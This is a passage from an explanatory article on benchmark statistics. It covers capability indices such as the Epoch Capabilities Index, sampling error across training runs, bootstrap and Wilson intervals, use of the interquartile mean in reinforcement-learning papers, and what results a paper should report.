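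If each model had only one of these results, an index that averages percentages would rank GPT-4, with 83 on the easy test, above GPT-5, with 50 on the hard one. The ability model accounts for the difference in difficulty and recovers 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. It can do this only if enough other models have results on both tests, so Ho and colleagues left out any model with three or fewer results.

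The method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI keeps up to date. The index stretches and shifts the scale to make the numbers easier to read.

The ability scale has no natural zero, so a score of 2.65 does not mean "66% more capable" than a score of 1.60. Comparing the gap with past progress is more informative. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the ability of the best models was rising by about 0.55 a year. At that rate, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 equals nearly two years of progress.

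The main assumption is that one number can describe a model's ability. If all slopes are positive, the more able of two models should score higher on every benchmark. Explorer and Polisher don't fit this pattern, because each scores higher on some tasks. If the equation ranks Polisher higher, its closest possible prediction for the first two tasks is 17.5 for both methods, which gives squared errors totalling 1,225. If it ranks Explorer higher, its closest possible prediction for the next four tasks is equal scores, and the squared errors total only 50. The fit therefore ranks Explorer higher, the reverse of the ranking by IQM or mean rank.

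Real models also deviate from the rule. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to score higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower on GeoBench, which uses images. They cite an analysis that found a second dimension in the same data, known as "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics. A buyer who needs a model for one kind of work should therefore look at the relevant benchmarks as well as the index.

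The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, even though the questions are the same. Ho and colleagues also think their difficulty estimates are too high for the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them. Like a sparse reward, a score near zero shows that a test is too hard for a model but gives little information about how far the model is from succeeding.

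### How much a score can vary by chance

The small table treats every score as exact. If a policy has a true success rate of p and researchers test it for n independent episodes, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

A 50% success rate measured over 100 episodes has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 7 points.

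If each score in the small table came from 100 episodes, Polisher's five-point lead over Baseline on any one task could easily be luck. Averaged over the four tasks, the lead would still be about 1.5 standard errors, while Explorer's 35-point leads would each be more than seven. The median, the IQM and the mean rank all rank Polisher first, even though the evidence for its improvement is much weaker than the evidence for Explorer's.

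Testing one policy for longer does not show what would happen if researchers trained the agent again. Suppose an algorithm's success rate averages 50% but varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 20 points. With five runs of 100 test episodes each, the standard error of the average is about 9.2 points. Treating the 500 episodes as independent would give a standard error of 2.2 points, far too low. Testing each run on ten times as many episodes would reduce the error only to 9.0 points, whereas 20 runs of 25 episodes would reduce it to 4.9 with the original total of 500 episodes.

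*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measured how the number of training runs affects the margin of error (half the width of the 95% interval) by training each baseline method 20 times in eight environments. The margin was about 90% of the average score with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first few runs happened to agree. In the hardest environments, the margin was still about 30% with 20 runs because the agent sometimes learned nothing useful.

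### Bootstrap intervals

Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting an interval for every summary, using a method called the stratified bootstrap:

1. For each task, draw N runs at random from the N runs available, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate the mean, IQM or other summary from the drawn scores.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

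The interval estimates how much the summary might change with new training runs on the same tasks. It does not cover the choice of tasks, because every draw includes all of them.

The bootstrap can fail badly on a single sparse task. An algorithm that finds the goal in 30% of training runs has a 34% chance of failing in all three of a researcher's runs. Resampling three failures only ever gives three failures, so the bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 0 and suggests certainty. For the same three runs, the Wilson interval, which is designed for counts of successes and failures, runs from 0 to 56%. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses Wilson intervals for the share of training runs that learn to reach the second phase of a task. With 50 runs, the interval is 92.9–100% if all succeed and 0–7.1% if none do.

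Pooling many tasks makes the bootstrap more reliable, but researchers disagree about how many runs it needs. Agarwal and colleagues tested it with 200 runs of one algorithm on 26 Atari games. The intervals for the median and IQM were good with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, tested other ways of weighting environments and concluded that each algorithm needs at least 100 runs per environment. Ten runs may be enough for an IQM over many games, but the evidence does not show that they are enough for every summary.

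### Use in 2025 and 2026

The tools Agarwal and colleagues proposed are now common. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches the IQM and performance profiles. In *Confidence Intervals for the Interquartile Mean*, Burushkina and Thomas (2026) note that researchers increasingly use the IQM and usually report it with an interval. They add that researchers still tend to discuss the IQM as a property of the scores they collected rather than of the distribution those scores came from. But an interval makes sense only if there is a fixed quantity that more runs would reveal.

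The IQM does not settle every comparison. On 40 Atari games, the policy-training method in *ANO* had the highest IQM, 93.5 against 92.9 for its closest rival, but that rival had the higher mean, 400 against 386. The paper reports a 95% interval of −10 to 11 points for the IQM gap and calls the gap statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the interval is more informative than the ranking.

Some papers combine the IQM with a weak choice of scale. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides each method's IQM return in an environment by the highest IQM return among the compared methods there, so the scale depends on which methods are included.

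*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* tests agents on modified versions of Atari games. It averages the scores across each game's versions before calculating the interquartile mean (IQM), so a game with many versions does not count more than the others.

### What a report should state

Readers can choose their own summary if a paper gives them the underlying results. The following table shows the results a paper could report for an imaginary kitchen robot with four subtasks.

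| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Full success | 60% of episodes |
| Subtasks completed | At least one in 90% of episodes, two in 80%, three in 70%, four in 60% |
| Time to success | Median of 140 steps in successful episodes, with a limit of 280 |
| Raw score | Average return of 3.0, measured at the end of training |
| Reference scores | 0 and 4, which give a normalised score of 75 |
| Episodes and runs | 10 training runs, 100 test episodes each |
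| Success rate of each run | 0, 0, 60, 70, 70, 75, 75, 80, 85 and 85% |

The last row shows that two of the ten runs never completed the task, which readers can't tell from the 60% or the 75. Time to success is best reported with the success rate, because a method that succeeds only in the easiest episodes can look fast.

Researchers should also report when in training they measured the score. Agarwal and colleagues found that CURL's published Atari results used the best score reached during training. When they scored DER, an older method, the same way, it scored far higher than CURL's published results, although CURL had appeared to be the better method.

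Scores for each run also let later researchers calculate intervals. *ReBRAC-v2* (2026), which compares offline methods on D4RL and OGBench, had such scores for only four methods. For the others, it entered each published task average five times so the software could calculate an IQM, but it gave no intervals because the copies didn't show how much the runs varied. It also retested some earlier methods at the end of training. On the pen task with human demonstrations, one method's score fell from a published 73.9 to 60.5 and another's rose from 64.6 to 77.0, which reversed their order.
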